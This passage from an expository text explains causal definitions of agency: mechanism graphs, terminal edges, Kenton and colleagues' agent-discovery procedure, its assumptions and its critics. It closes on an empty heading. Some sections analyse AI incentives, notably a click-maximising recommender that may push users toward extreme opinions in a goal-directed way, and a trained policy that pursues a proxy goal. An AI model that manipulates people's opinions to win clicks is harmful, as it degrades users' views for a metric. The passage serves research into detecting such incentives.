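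Let D′, X′ and U′ stand for the mechanisms of the three variables. D′ is the mouse's decision rule, X′ is fixed by p, and U′ is fixed by q. Changing p alone can change the mouse's rule, so an arrow runs from X′ to D′. Changing q alone can also change the rule, so another arrow runs from U′ to D′. No arrow runs from D′ to X′ or U′, because the mouse's rule doesn't affect how slippery the ice is or where the cheese usually is.

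An arrow between mechanisms means that some change would produce a response under some conditions, not that every change would. Here, the chance of getting the cheese by aiming right minus the chance by aiming left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the better choice depends only on whether p and q are on the same side of one half. If p rises from 0.75 to 0.85, the mouse gets the cheese more often but has no reason to change its rule. If q is exactly 0.5, it has no reason to respond to any change in p. An experimenter who tries a few changes and sees no response therefore has not shown that the arrow is missing.

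If the experimenter secretly puts the cheese on the left for only one trial, after the mouse has learned to aim right, the mouse will still aim right. It gets the cheese only if it slips, which happens with probability 0.25. This failure to adapt does not count against the mouse being an agent, because it had no chance to find out that the cheese had moved.

If the mouse could see the cheese before choosing, we would have to add another object-level variable to the model for the cheese's position. The best policy would be to aim at the cheese whenever p is above one half and away from it whenever p is below. Lowering q would make the mouse run left on most trials, but its policy would not change. A change in behaviour that looks like adaptation from outside may therefore be an ordinary response to an observation.

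### Terminal edges

The mouse responds to the ice because the ice affects whether it gets the cheese, but in the model it responds to the cheese for no further reason. Kenton and colleagues mark this difference by calling the arrow from U′ to D′ a terminal edge.

To decide whether an arrow is terminal, they remove a variable's effects. They do this by changing the mechanism of every variable that directly depends on it, so that those variables ignore their object-level causes. The interventions are on mechanisms because the agent must have a chance to adapt to them. An arrow from the mechanism of an outcome W to the mechanism of an action D is terminal if it meets two conditions:

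- The outcome cut: after W has lost its effects, D's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism.
- The action cut: after D has lost its effects, D's mechanism no longer responds to W's mechanism.

To apply the outcome cut to the mouse's position, the experimenter could give the mouse cheese on 70% of trials wherever it ended up. The ice would then not affect whether the mouse gets cheese, so the mouse would stop responding to p. The arrow from X′ to D′ is therefore not terminal. The arrow from U′ to D′ passes the outcome cut automatically, because nothing in the model depends on whether the mouse gets the cheese.

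For the action cut, imagine a conveyor belt that carries the mouse to the right on 75% of trials, whichever way it tries to go. Its chance of getting the cheese is then 0.70 when q is 0.9 and 0.30 when q is 0.1, whether it aims left or right. The mouse is worse off after the change, but it has no reason to alter its rule because nothing it does can help. The arrow from U′ to D′ passes the action cut and so is terminal.

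A variable is a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, and a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one. In the mouse example, D is the decision and U is the utility. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) write in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* that the method finds agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

A terminal edge shows which variable the system responds to for its own sake, but not which values it favours. A mouse that disliked cheese would aim left when p is 0.75 and q is 0.9, and would reverse its choice whenever the first mouse did, so both mice would have the same graph. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to look at which way each mouse changes its choice.

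### Why the action cut is necessary

Mechanisms can respond to one another without anything acting for the sake of an outcome. Suppose rainwater can run down either of two equally deep gullies, and it wears away the soft rock in the left one faster than the hard rock in the right one. After many storms, the left gully is deeper and takes most of the water. If the rocks were swapped, the right gully would take most of it. The water's path therefore depends on the effects of its flow, much as the mouse's choice depends on the effects of its choices.

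The action cut distinguishes the water from the mouse. If someone lined both gullies with concrete, so that the water no longer wore them away, and then deepened one by machine, the water would still follow the deeper gully. It responds to the depth whether or not its own flow contributes to it, so the arrow is not terminal and the water is not making a decision. The mouse on the conveyor belt, by contrast, stops responding once its choice has no effect.

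Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar arrow in a content recommender, which tries to maximise the number of clicks predicted by a model of the user. Engineers built the model from data about past users. If what people saw began to affect their opinions differently, the data would change and the model would predict different clicks. The mechanism for the predicted clicks therefore responds to the mechanism for people's opinions. Nothing in the diagram depends on the predicted clicks, so the action cut removes nothing and the response continues. This means the arrow is not terminal and the prediction is not a decision.

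The recommender's policy depends on how the predictions work, so it adapts indirectly to how recommendations change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues say this suggests that the software may influence people's opinions in a goal-directed way. *Agent Incentives* had found no incentive to influence opinions in a diagram without mechanisms, probably because that paper assumed a different way of building the user model.

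### The rock and the ball

For the rock in the pipe, the object-level variables are the rock's size and the flow of water, with an arrow from size to flow. Widening the pipe changes the mechanism for the flow but not the mechanism for the rock's size. No arrow enters the mechanism for the rock's size, so the rock has no terminal edge and is not an agent, however well it fits the pipe.

The definition also excludes the ball in a bowl, which caused Nagel so much trouble. If we treat the direction in which the ball rolls as its action, we can change the effects of that action without changing the slope, for example by installing a lift at the bottom that carries the ball back to the rim. The ball will keep rolling down however many times the lift returns it. It compensates for a push because the push leaves the slope unchanged, but it does not adapt when rolling down no longer leads to rest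 at the bottom. This reason for excluding the ball does not depend on how many parts it has or whether its variables are independent.

### Acting for a reason without adapting

The definition assumes that anything that acts for a reason would adapt if its actions had different effects. It applies only to changes that are visible to the agent, so an agent that does not know about a change is not a serious counterexample. Mishra and colleagues imagine that the worker in the hiring example receives another job offer while the firm receives new hiring quotas, and that neither hears the other's news. Each can adapt only to its own change, so the firm's failure to respond to the worker's offer is not evidence about whether the firm has a goal.

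This reply makes the definition harder to apply, since the investigator must establish that the system could have noticed the change. It is easy enough to tell a person about the change, or to give a mouse many trials in which to notice it. With an unfamiliar system, the best evidence that it has noticed a change may be that it adapts. An investigator who accepted no other evidence could attribute every failure to adapt to ignorance, so no result would count against agency.

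Mishra and colleagues also show that an agent can adapt to a change that will not last. Alice and Bob are prisoners who must each cooperate or defect. They serve one year each if both cooperate and two years each if both defect. If only one defects, that one goes free and the other serves five years. The experimenter tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will now go free if both cooperate. The experimenter may keep this promise or cancel the change after Alice has chosen. Her reasons for cooperating are the same in both cases, although the consequences differ. She responds to the information she receives, which is accurate only if the experimenter keeps the promise.

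Some agents know about a change but cannot respond to it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if Mr Jones's sprinkler broke, he would have no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the lawn, though he could still walk around his garden. Someone who has posted a letter cannot take it back, but they had a reason for posting it. To find that reason, an investigator would have to ask what the sender would have done if they had learned of the change before posting the letter. The same issue arises for a policy that no longer learns, because the capacity to adapt may belong to an earlier training process.

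Systems can also differ in how long they take to adapt. MacDermott and colleagues compare a person who puts on a coat with a species that grows warmer fur over many generations. Kenton and colleagues compare policies after learning has finished, so their test does not distinguish a mouse that adapts in three trials from one that needs three thousand. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how fast a system adapts, how its performance afterwards compares with what it would have been without the change, and which changes it can cope with. With these measures, the definition allows for degrees instead of only a yes-or-no answer.

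### Indifference and commitment

An agent may care too little about an outcome for the preference to affect what it does. A firm that would like to be popular but always puts profit first will charge the same price however prices affect its popularity, as long as no two prices are ever equally profitable. No experiment on its prices can then reveal that it would like to be popular. Kenton and colleagues accept that their method detects a utility only if it is important enough to shape the agent's behaviour.

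Ties between decision rules cause a different difficulty. Hammond and colleagues let the agent choose any of the best rules, but Kenton and colleagues assume that each agent ranks its rules in a fixed order and picks the first of the best ones. Without this assumption, the action cut could give the wrong answer. On the conveyor belt, aiming left and aiming right are always equally good. A mouse that happened to aim right when q was 0.9 and left when q was 0.1 would seem to respond to the cheese even though its choice had no effect. The arrow from U′ to D′ would then no longer count as terminal, and the mouse would not count as an agent.

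A deeper objection concerns people who follow a rule regardless of the consequences. Suppose someone always tells the truth because she thinks lying is wrong. She acts for a reason, but she would not change her policy if telling the truth had different effects. One reply is that she is not goal-directed in this respect, because she does not act for the sake of an outcome. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, treats goal-directedness and acting for reasons as separate dimensions of agency, which allows someone to act for a reason without being goal-directed. Kenton and colleagues mean only reasons that concern an expected outcome. On this reading their premise is plausible, but the definition covers less than the phrase "acting for reasons" suggests.

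Another reply is to treat telling the truth as an outcome. If the meanings of words changed, the truth-teller would say different words to remain truthful, so she does adapt to how her words affect whether she has told the truth. She then counts as an agent, but only if the modeller includes a variable for truthfulness, which someone interested only in later consequences would leave out. If a modeller can always add a variable that describes the action as its own goal, the definition excludes much less than it first seems to.

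Other commitments are strategic. In an example from Mishra and colleagues, a leader chooses between T and B, and a follower then chooses between L and R. The leader does better with T whatever the follower does. Without commitment, they play T and L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader binds itself to B in advance, the follower's best response is R, and the leader gets 3. In the causal model, the commitment is an intervention that fixes the leader's decision rule, so the rule no longer responds to anything.

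If the definition is applied only after the commitment, the leader does not count as making a decision, even though it bound itself because of the effect on the follower. The natural solution is to include the earlier decision to commit. That decision does adapt, because the leader would have no reason to bind itself to the worse action if the follower were going to ignore the commitment. A rule that someone would keep regardless of its effects can therefore be evidence of a goal, provided they chose the rule for its effects.

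### Adapting without acting for a reason

The converse assumption is that anything that adapts in this way acts for a reason. The action cut rules out many counterexamples, such as the rainwater, but not simple devices built to adapt. Suppose an engineer adds a detector for the type of grass to the rain sensor in the garden. The valve now opens on dry days if the lawn needs water, and stays shut if water does not affect the lawn, for example because it is plastic. Its rule responds to how watering affects the grass and stops responding when watering has no effect, so the device could meet both conditions for a terminal edge.

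Many people would deny that the valve has a reason to water the lawn. A defender of the causal definition can reply that the valve does what Mr Jones does in the cases the engineer foresaw, and that it is less of an agent because it handles fewer cases. If the lawn needed salt water or watering at night, Mr Jones could learn this but the valve could not. On this view, the two differ in how many changes they can adapt to, which MacDermott and colleagues propose to measure.

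Someone who thinks that a reason must be something the system itself takes into account will not accept this. They would say that only the engineer has a reason, because the valve is simply wired to respond. The causal definition cannot settle the disagreement, because it leaves out, by design, how a system adapts. It is better understood as a definition of goal-directedness than as an account of having reasons. Understood that way, it counts the sensor as a borderline case, a very limited agent.

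### The future and the past

It can seem paradoxical that an action depends on its own consequences. In *Saving Time* (2021), Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts the paradox and describes agency as "time travel", a way for the future to affect the past. His explanation doesn't require anything to travel backwards, because an abstract model of the consequences comes before the choice, and the actual consequences come after it.

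Kenton and colleagues say their definition closely matches Garrabrant's. In the mouse example, events run forwards from the choice to the position to the cheese. The arrows between mechanisms run the other way, from the rules for position and cheese to the rule for choosing.

The backward arrows appear because the diagram combines successive rounds of learning into one. For example, an algorithm might repeatedly pull one of several levers and receive a reward. In the first round, the reward depends on the lever and the machine's payout rule. The algorithm then uses the lever and the reward to set its policy for the second round. All of these influences run forwards in time. If the diagram leaves out the first round's lever and reward, an arrow runs directly from the first round's payout rule to the second round's policy. Merging the two payout rules into one variable, and the two policies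 into another, produces a diagram of a single round, in which the payout rule influences the policy even though the reward comes after the choice.

Garrabrant's agent models the future consequences of its actions, but Kenton and colleagues' definition doesn't require this. An algorithm that repeats whatever has been rewarded may have no such model, yet it is an agent on their definition because it adapts when the payout rule changes. It uses past rewards instead of a forecast. A firm that launches a single product has no earlier launches to learn from, so if its price depends on how customers will respond, something like Garrabrant's abstract model has to connect the two.

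Garrabrant doubted that ordinary causal graphs could represent such a model. When one variable is a simplified version of another, the detailed version determines it, so the natural arrow runs from the detailed version to the simplified one. But in his account, the simplified version of the consequences has to come first. Mechanism variables avoid part of this problem, because the rule that governs where the cheese usually is exists before any particular trial and is not a summary of that trial's result. However, they represent the rule, not the agent's idea of it. If the two differ, as they did when the experimenter misled Alice, the policy will follow the agent's idea.

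## Identifying agents by experiment: the algorithms, their assumptions and their failures

The mouse example is simple enough that we can work out its graph by thinking about what a hungry mouse would do. For less familiar systems, Kenton and colleagues give a procedure that turns a list of variables and the results of experiments on them into an influence diagram. The procedure finds the arrows, labels the terminal edges, then uses the labels to identify the decisions, the utilities and the agents they belong to.

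### Finding the arrows

To find out whether one variable directly influences another, the procedure fixes all the other variables, changes the first, and checks whether the probabilities of the second change. If those probabilities change under any setting of the other variables, it draws an arrow from the first to the second. Kenton and colleagues call this leave-one-out causal discovery, because each experiment sets every variable except one. Indirect influences do not produce arrows, because the other variables stay fixed. The method also works where mechanisms form a loop, as they do for the worker and the firm.

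Ruling out an arrow takes much more work than finding one. As the mouse example showed, a few changes without a response are not enough, so the procedure must try every combination of values before concluding that there is no arrow.

The mouse model has six variables: the choice, the position, the cheese, and a mechanism for each. If each variable had only two values, there would be 2⁵ = 32 ways to set five of them and leave the sixth free. Any of the six could be the free one, so the procedure could need

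6 × 2⁵ = 192 experiments

With n two-valued variables the number is n × 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 24,576 for twelve variables and over ten million for twenty. Two values are also too few for some mechanisms. Even if nothing is random, the mouse's position can depend on its aim in four ways: it may reach the square it aims for, reach the opposite one, always go left or always go right. The cheese can depend on the position in four ways too. Giving these two mechanisms four values each raises the total from 192 to 640. Every experiment that measures a mechanism also takes many trials.

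In an online discussion of Kenton and colleagues' work, Zachary Kenton guessed that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of ordered pairs does grow this way, from 30 for six variables to 132 for twelve, but his guess doesn't account for having to test each pair under different settings of the other variables, which may be necessary. Faster methods exist, but they require further assumptions. Kenton also suggested merging variables when there are too many. He expected that this would not change whether the procedure finds any agent, but could change how many it finds.

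### From arrows to agents

The procedure stops with an error if it finds an arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism, or from a mechanism to an object-level variable other than its own. Criticising Kenton and colleagues' method, Roman Leventov objected that people can change their policy in response to a single event. Such a change would add an arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism, and the procedure would reject the graph. A modeller can avoid this by treating the event as part of an earlier round, as in the example of the levers, but only if the policy stays the same throughout the round under study.

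The procedure applies the outcome cut and the action cut to each arrow between mechanisms. An arrow passes the outcome cut if the response remains under at least one way of removing the outcome's effects. It passes the action cut only if the response disappears under every way of removing the action's effects. Arrows that pass both cuts are terminal edges.

After identifying the decisions and utilities, the procedure assigns them to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects them. For example, a firm may set both its prices and its advertising budget for the sake of profit. Terminal edges then run from the mechanism for profit to the mechanisms for both decisions, so the two decisions and the profit belong to one agent. A rival firm that cares only about its own profit would be a separate agent, even though each firm's policy responds to the other's.

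### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct influence diagram if the system meets five assumptions:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility. Paths from its decisions to its utilities connect them into a single group, which is separate from every other agent's group.
2. Every agent makes the best available choice in every situation, whatever the experimenter has done to the mechanisms.
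3. Each agent breaks ties between equally good decision rules in a fixed order.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way.

The mouse example shows how the proof uses these assumptions. The experimenter removes the ice, so that the mouse always reaches the square it aims for, and puts the cheese on the right in every trial. The fifth assumption guarantees that the experimenter can do this, and the second guarantees that the mouse will aim right. If the experimenter then moves the cheese permanently to the left, the mouse aims left, and the procedure draws an arrow. The first assumption ensures that every decision has some path to a utility along which the experimenter can run the same test. The third assumption prevents unmotivated switches, like those of the mouse on the conveyor belt,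 from affecting the action cut.

The theorem shows that the procedure will find every agent in a suitable system, but not that everything it finds is an agent, because the fourth assumption stipulates that nothing else can pass the test. The valve with a grass detector could pass both cuts, so someone who denies that the valve decides anything must say that the garden violates this assumption.

Few real systems satisfy the second assumption, which covers every situation, including those that the agent's own earlier choices would prevent. An AI system usually performs well only in situations that resemble its training. If it fails to notice a better option, it may not respond when an optimal agent would, so the procedure misses an arrow. Randomness in learning can cause the opposite mistake, because two training runs may produce different policies although nothing relevant has changed, and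 the procedure could count the difference as a response. During the action cut, this mistake would make the procedure wrongly classify the action as not being a decision.

Kenton and colleagues also give milder conditions under which the procedure finds a decision, though it may then report false ones too. The model must include the agent's utility or a variable on the path to it, and that variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must be able to make a change that alters the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to that change. A mouse that learns slowly and sometimes chooses badly could still meet these conditions.

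The fifth assumption is realistic for a simulated mouse, because a programmer can rewrite the simulation, but nobody can arbitrarily change how a person's opinions depend on what the person reads. Leventov goes too far in arguing that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and it can be observed only through its object-level variable. A law of physics is not imaginary just because nobody can change it. But an experimental test of agency cannot use changes that no experimenter can make, so for people and institutions the procedure often has to rely on a model of how they would respond.

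Before any of the five assumptions can apply, someone has to sort the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms. In the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' work, Ryan Carey, who co-wrote Hammond and colleagues' paper, objected that a physical system does not come sorted in this way. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the work under discussion, agreed that the method needs such a division, but replied that repeated interactions provide a natural one. The sorting can determine whether the procedure finds an agent. MacDermott and colleagues describe a version of the mouse example that has essentially the same causal model but no variables labelled as mechanisms, and the procedure finds no agent in it.

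### Two agents or one in an actor-critic system

The actor-critic system from the first section shows what the procedure adds to a modeller's judgement. Let Q stand for the critic's predictions, A for the actor's action, S for the state that the action affects, and R for the reward that follows. The actor's utility is Y, the reward that the critic predicts for the chosen action. The critic's utility measures accuracy:

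W = −(R − Y)²

Suppose there are two actions, a and b. Action a leads to a good state with probability 0.2, and b with probability 0.7. The system receives a reward with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad one. An accurate critic predicts

- for a: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
- for b: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The experimenter now swaps the effects of the two actions, either letting the critic learn about the change or holding its predictions fixed.

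| Situation | Prediction for a | Prediction for b | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original effects | 0.26 | 0.66 | b |
| Effects swapped, critic relearns | 0.66 | 0.26 | a |
| Effects swapped, predictions held fixed | 0.26 | 0.66 | b |

The critic's mechanism responds directly to the mechanism for the state, but the actor's mechanism responds to it only through the critic. The two terminal edges run from the mechanism for Y to the actor's mechanism and from the mechanism for W to the critic's mechanism. These edges are not connected, so the procedure identifies two agents.

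The misleading diagram described earlier, in which only the critic makes a decision, came from a doubt that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2019 about using influence diagrams to analyse incentives. Kenton and colleagues' procedure marks the actor's choice as a decision too, which rules out that diagram. But the procedure does not yet provide the right safety analysis, because the standard graphical test for an incentive to influence something applies to diagrams with one agent, and this system has two. A suitable test would have to detect the influence that the actor and critic exert together.

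A coarser model that includes only the action, the state and the reward avoids the difficulty. The procedure then finds a single agent that chooses actions for the sake of reward. The state and the reward now lie on the path from the agent's decision to its utility, so the standard test finds an incentive to influence both.

Kenton and colleagues proposed the coarse diagram as an accurate description but did not prove that it was one. Jørgensen and colleagues supplied a proof. They require the two models to give the same probabilities for the action, the state and the reward, both before and after every change to how these variables work. In the detailed model, the actor picks b if the critic predicts at least as much reward for b as for a. Replacing the predictions with the formula for them gives the coarse agent's rule, which is to pick b if

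s_b × r_good + (1 − s_b) × r_bad ≥ s_a × r_good + (1 − s_a) × r_bad

Here s_a and s_b are the probabilities that actions a and b lead to the good state, and r_good and r_bad are the probabilities of reward in the good and bad states. The two sides are the expected rewards for b and a, so the combined system behaves exactly as if it were maximising reward.

This holds only while the critic is accurate. In the last row of the table, a reward-maximising agent would choose a, but the actor chooses b. Jørgensen and colleagues assume that the critic always predicts correctly for both actions, although W scores only its prediction for the action taken. A real critic would need to see both actions tried, so the single-agent model could give wrong predictions for a while after each change.

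### Influence through a model of the user

Suppose the content recommender from the previous section must choose between a calm article and an angry one. Past users made five further clicks after a calm article and eight after an angry one, because angry articles made their opinions more extreme and people with extreme opinions clicked more. A predictor fitted to these data predicts more clicks for the angry article, so the recommender shows it. If angry articles had not changed users' opinions, past users might have clicked only four times after reading one. The predictor would then predict more clicks for the calm article, and the recommender would show that one instead.

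The ordinary influence diagram has no arrows between mechanisms, so it does not show that the recommender's policy depends on how articles change opinions. Kenton and colleagues give a third algorithm that turns an influence diagram into a graph with mechanisms, but it cannot restore the arrow into the predictor's mechanism, because that arrow is not terminal and leaves no mark on the influence diagram. They conclude that an analysis of incentives based on the ordinary diagram is trustworthy only when the mechanisms of all non-decisions have no incoming arrows.

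Whether the recommender has such an arrow depends on how its engineers built the predictor. Leventov points out that the predictor might be a fixed formula, such as one that converts the strength of a user's existing preference into a number of clicks. Its predictions would then stay the same even if people started reacting to articles differently, so the recommender could not adapt. Two recommenders with the same influence diagram can therefore differ in whether they influence opinions in a goal-directed way.

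The actor in the actor-critic system pursues only predictions, but its choices follow the real reward because the critic keeps learning. The first recommender likewise pursues only predicted clicks, and its predictor is regularly updated. Someone who says that the actor and critic together seek reward therefore has similar grounds for saying that the recommender and its predictor together exploit changes in opinion, rather than affecting opinions only incidentally.

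### Agents that the procedure merges or misses

Kenton and colleagues describe two kinds of system that violate the first assumption and lead to a wrong influence diagram. They believe that in both cases the procedure finds the right arrows between mechanisms but goes wrong when it identifies agents from the graph.

The procedure can fail to separate agents in an assistance game, in which a robot tries to help a human whose preferences it cannot observe directly. The human knows the preferences and acts on them, the robot watches and acts in turn, and both have the same utility. Terminal edges connect all their decisions to that utility, so the procedure treats the human and the robot as one agent. Looking for loops among the decision rules might fix this. A single agent that remembers what it has seen and done can settle its last decision rule first and work backwards, so its rules need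 not form a loop. If the decisions assigned to one agent do form a loop, they may belong to several agents.

It matters whether the procedure merges such agents, because two agents with the same utility may not behave like one, depending on how they reason. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, each of two agents chooses 0 or 1. Both receive 1 point if they both choose 0, 2 points if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would choose 1 for each. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0, because either would lose a point by switching alone. But if each assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, both would choose 1, and treating them as one agent would give the right prediction.

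The procedure can also miss an agent whose decision affects its utility only through someone else's policy. Suppose an orchard owner can plant clover in her field, and a beekeeper decides each spring whether to put his hives there. The clover gives him more honey, and his bees improve her fruit harvest by pollinating the trees. He must place the hives before the clover comes up, so he relies on what she usually does. Planting clover this year cannot affect this year's fruit, but a policy of planting it every year can improve her harvests, because he will learn to bring the hives.

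When the procedure tests the owner's policy, it holds the beekeeper's policy fixed. Planting clover then makes no difference to her harvest, so the procedure records no response and classifies both the clover and the fruit as things that just happen. The same problem arises for the leader in the previous section, who bound itself to an action to change what the follower would do. The problem could be common among AI systems, since Jørgensen and colleagues note that these systems may interact with copies of themselves or have access to each other's parameters. A system whose policy others can inspect has a reason to choose that policy for its effect on them, and the theorem's assumptions rule this out.

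### The principle of independent mechanisms

Many methods in causal machine learning assume that causal mechanisms are independent. This means that changing one mechanism does not change any other, as already discussed, and that knowing one mechanism provides no information about another. Kenton and colleagues point out that agents violate the second condition too, since someone who knows a firm's pricing rule can infer something about its customers.

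The principle therefore fails for any agent's decision rule and any mechanism that affects which decision rule is best for an agent. Methods based on it may give wrong results on data about societies or data from reinforcement-learning systems during training. Kenton and colleagues hope that their procedure can find where mechanisms depend on each other, so that researchers can apply those methods elsewhere. This would help only where experiments are possible, since the procedure can't work from observations alone.

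In the other direction, Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if none of the mechanisms in a group responds to anything, merging the group into one variable cannot create an agent whose behaviour changes with its circumstances. The result assumes that every change in the coarse model corresponds to some change in the detailed one, and that the coarse model keeps all the information about the merged variable's direct causes.

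### Later work on the assumptions

Several later papers loosen the requirements, but the correctness theorem does not cover these versions. Hammond and colleagues model rational behaviour with a "rationality relation", which lists the decision rules an agent might adopt given how everything else works. Optimal play is one such relation, and Jørgensen and colleagues note that others could represent nearly optimal choices or a particular learning method. Mishra and colleagues drop the requirement that every agent know about every change. MacDermott and colleagues' score for goal-directedness requires neither mechanism variables nor utility variables.

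*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) applies the leave-one-out idea in reverse, using an agent's policies to discover the causal structure of its environment. The investigator mixes two versions of the environment in different proportions and finds the proportion at which the agent's best decision changes. With enough mixtures, the investigator can recover the causal graph of everything that affects the agent's utility, for almost all influence diagrams that satisfy the paper's assumptions. Like Kenton and colleagues' theorem, this result relies on optimal policies and a very wide range of interventions.

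Kenton and colleagues analysed their examples by reasoning about what optimal agents would do, not by experimenting on trained systems. Replying to doubts about practicality, Everitt wrote that an algorithm to list all the agents in an environment is "not possible, at least not yet". He thinks Kenton and colleagues' method is valuable mainly because one could run the experiment in principle, which makes claims about agents precise. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it gives up much of the promise to discover agents from data.

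Jørgensen and colleagues came closer to a practical test by simulating five countries and 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen weighs the benefits of their own country's pollution against the harm from global pollution. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to predict how the preferences attributed to each country should change in response. They then tested whether treating each country as one rational agent predicted its pollution after 500 new changes.

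When each country adopted its citizens' median vote, the average error, summed over the five countries, was 0.142, compared with 1.248 for a baseline that ignored the changes in preferences. When each country let a randomly chosen citizen decide, the error was 5.077, slightly worse than the baseline's 4.645. The first result suggests that voting can make a group of people respond like a single agent. The second is harder to interpret. The country always acts on the wishes of one perfectly rational citizen, but because that citizen is chosen at random each time, no single prediction can match the results.

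## Whether the adaptation may lie in design, training or evolution

If someone replaces a room's heater with a cooling unit, the thermostat still switches the unit on whenever the temperature falls below 20 °C, and the room gets colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so by itself it is not an agent on Kenton and colleagues' definition. But if its designers had known that it would control a cooling unit, they would probably have made it switch on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent when considered together with its creation process, meaning the design, training or selection that produced it.

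They judge a frozen reinforcement-learning policy the same way. A software mouse, for example, might train in a simulation of the icy box, where it can see the cheese before it chooses. During training, it reaches the square it aims for with probability 0.75, so it learns to aim at the cheese and gets it on 75% of trials. The programmer then stops the learning and changes the ice so that this probability falls to 0.25. The frozen policy still aims at the cheese and now gets it on 25% of trials. With further training, it would learn to aim away from the cheese and would again get it on 75% of trials.

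Both verdicts depend on when the experimenter makes the change. A change to the heater can affect the thermostat's rule if it comes before the designers have chosen the rule, but not after the device has left the factory. A causal graph of the finished thermostat therefore has no arrow into the mechanism for its switching, while a graph of the same device that also covers its design has one.

### For and against counting the creation process

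Leaving out the creation process puts the thermostat in the same category as the rock in the pipe. But the thermostat switches on in the cold because its designers knew that heaters warm rooms, while the rock's size has nothing to do with the water. An investigator who looked only at the finished thermostat would have to treat its success as a coincidence.

There is also a practical reason to count adaptation during training. Suppose a company trains a recommender on users' clicks and then freezes it. If angry articles win clicks by changing people's opinions, as in the earlier example, training will have favoured showing them. An investigator who tests only the frozen policy will find that it never adapts, and may conclude that its effect on opinions is incidental. But training would have produced a different policy if opinions had reacted differently. Kenton and colleagues say that when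 the aim is to detect goal-directed behaviour, the relevant notion of agency often includes the process that created the agent, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

An obvious objection to counting a system's creation process as part of the agent is that it credits the wrong thing with the goal. A plumber who chooses a rock because it fits a pipe would have chosen a larger rock for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together pass the test. But the plumber does all the adapting and would pass without the rock. Including the creation process also conflicts with how most people think of an agent, as a physical object that exists at a particular time. A thermostat's creation process may include engineers who died before the thermostat was first used.

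Including the creation process can also change which goal the test identifies. Suppose the thermostat's manufacturer cares only about sales, and the model includes sales as a variable. If sales stopped depending on room temperature, the manufacturer would no longer care what heaters do. The arrow from the mechanism for temperature is therefore not terminal, and keeping the room at 20 °C is only a means of selling thermostats.

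Training can produce a similar mismatch. If a lamp stood over the cheese in every training trial, the software mouse might learn to aim for the lamp. It would still count as pursuing cheese when considered together with its training, because training would have produced a different policy if the cheese had been elsewhere. But if the programmer separated the lamp from the cheese after training, the mouse would go to the lamp. Predicting what the frozen policy will do therefore requires examining the policy as well as the training.

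Everitt accepts part of the objection. When Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, Everitt replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. He said it therefore reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers. He suggested reserving "proper agents" for systems that are agents in themselves. People would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

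This distinction removes much of the disagreement. The designers would have responded to a different heater, but the finished thermostat does not. An investigator can report both facts by saying which changes would have led to a different policy and at what stage, without deciding whether the factory is part of the agent.

### Evolution without a designer

Evolution is a harder case than design, because nobody in it knows how the world works. To see whether it passes the test, suppose that the mice in the original icy box cannot see the cheese and cannot learn. Each mouse inherits a tendency to aim right or left, and has offspring in proportion to its chance of getting the cheese. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, that chance is 0.70 for mice that aim right and 0.30 for mice that aim left. If half the mice aim right at first, their share of the next generation is

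(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.70

Their share rises to about 0.84 in the next generation and 0.93 in the one after. If the cheese had usually been on the left, the mice that aim left would have spread at the same rate. No mouse changes its policy, but the mix of policies in the population responds to what those policies achieve.

The population also passes the action cut. On the conveyor belt, both kinds of mouse are equally likely to get the cheese, so neither kind spreads, no matter where the cheese usually is. In a small population the proportions would still drift by chance, but the cheese's usual location would not affect the probability of drifting either way.

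A population can adapt only while it contains some variety. Once the last left-aiming mouse has died, moving the cheese doesn't change where the mice go until a mutation produces another. A learning algorithm that has stopped trying one of its actions has the same problem.

### Wright's analysis

Philosophers had already tried to define goals and functions by how a thing came to be there. In an article of 1973 and a book of 1976, Larry Wright proposed that a system does B for the sake of G if it meets two conditions:

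- The tendency condition: B tends to bring about G.
- The "because" condition: B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Wright analysed functions in a similar way. The function of X is Z if Z results from X being there, and X is there because it results in Z. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, describes much of the work of the next twenty years as a refinement of Wright's idea, though several of the people who did that work rejected the description.

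In the mouse's graph, the tendency condition corresponds to the arrows from the mouse's choice to its position and from its position to the cheese. The "because" condition corresponds to the arrows from X′ and U′ to D′, through which the effects of the mouse's choices influence its decision rule, and the arrow from D′ to D, through which the rule produces the choice. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, reads the "because" condition as a claim that the causal connection between B and G is a cause of B. Mechanism variables represent such connections, so an arrow from one mechanism to another is a natural way to draw this claim.

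Nothing alchemists do tends to produce the philosopher's stone, so on Wright's analysis they do not act for the sake of making it. On the causal definition they might, because if some recipe did produce the stone and they knew it, they would switch to that recipe. No experimenter can make a recipe produce the stone, but the change makes sense as a thought experiment. Wright's conditions also do not separate ends from means. The mouse aims right because this tends to take it to the right-hand square, so by those conditions it aims right for the sake of being there as well as for the cheese. The outcome cut is needed to show that the mouse cares about the square only because of the cheese.

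### Leaks, ice and other counterexamples

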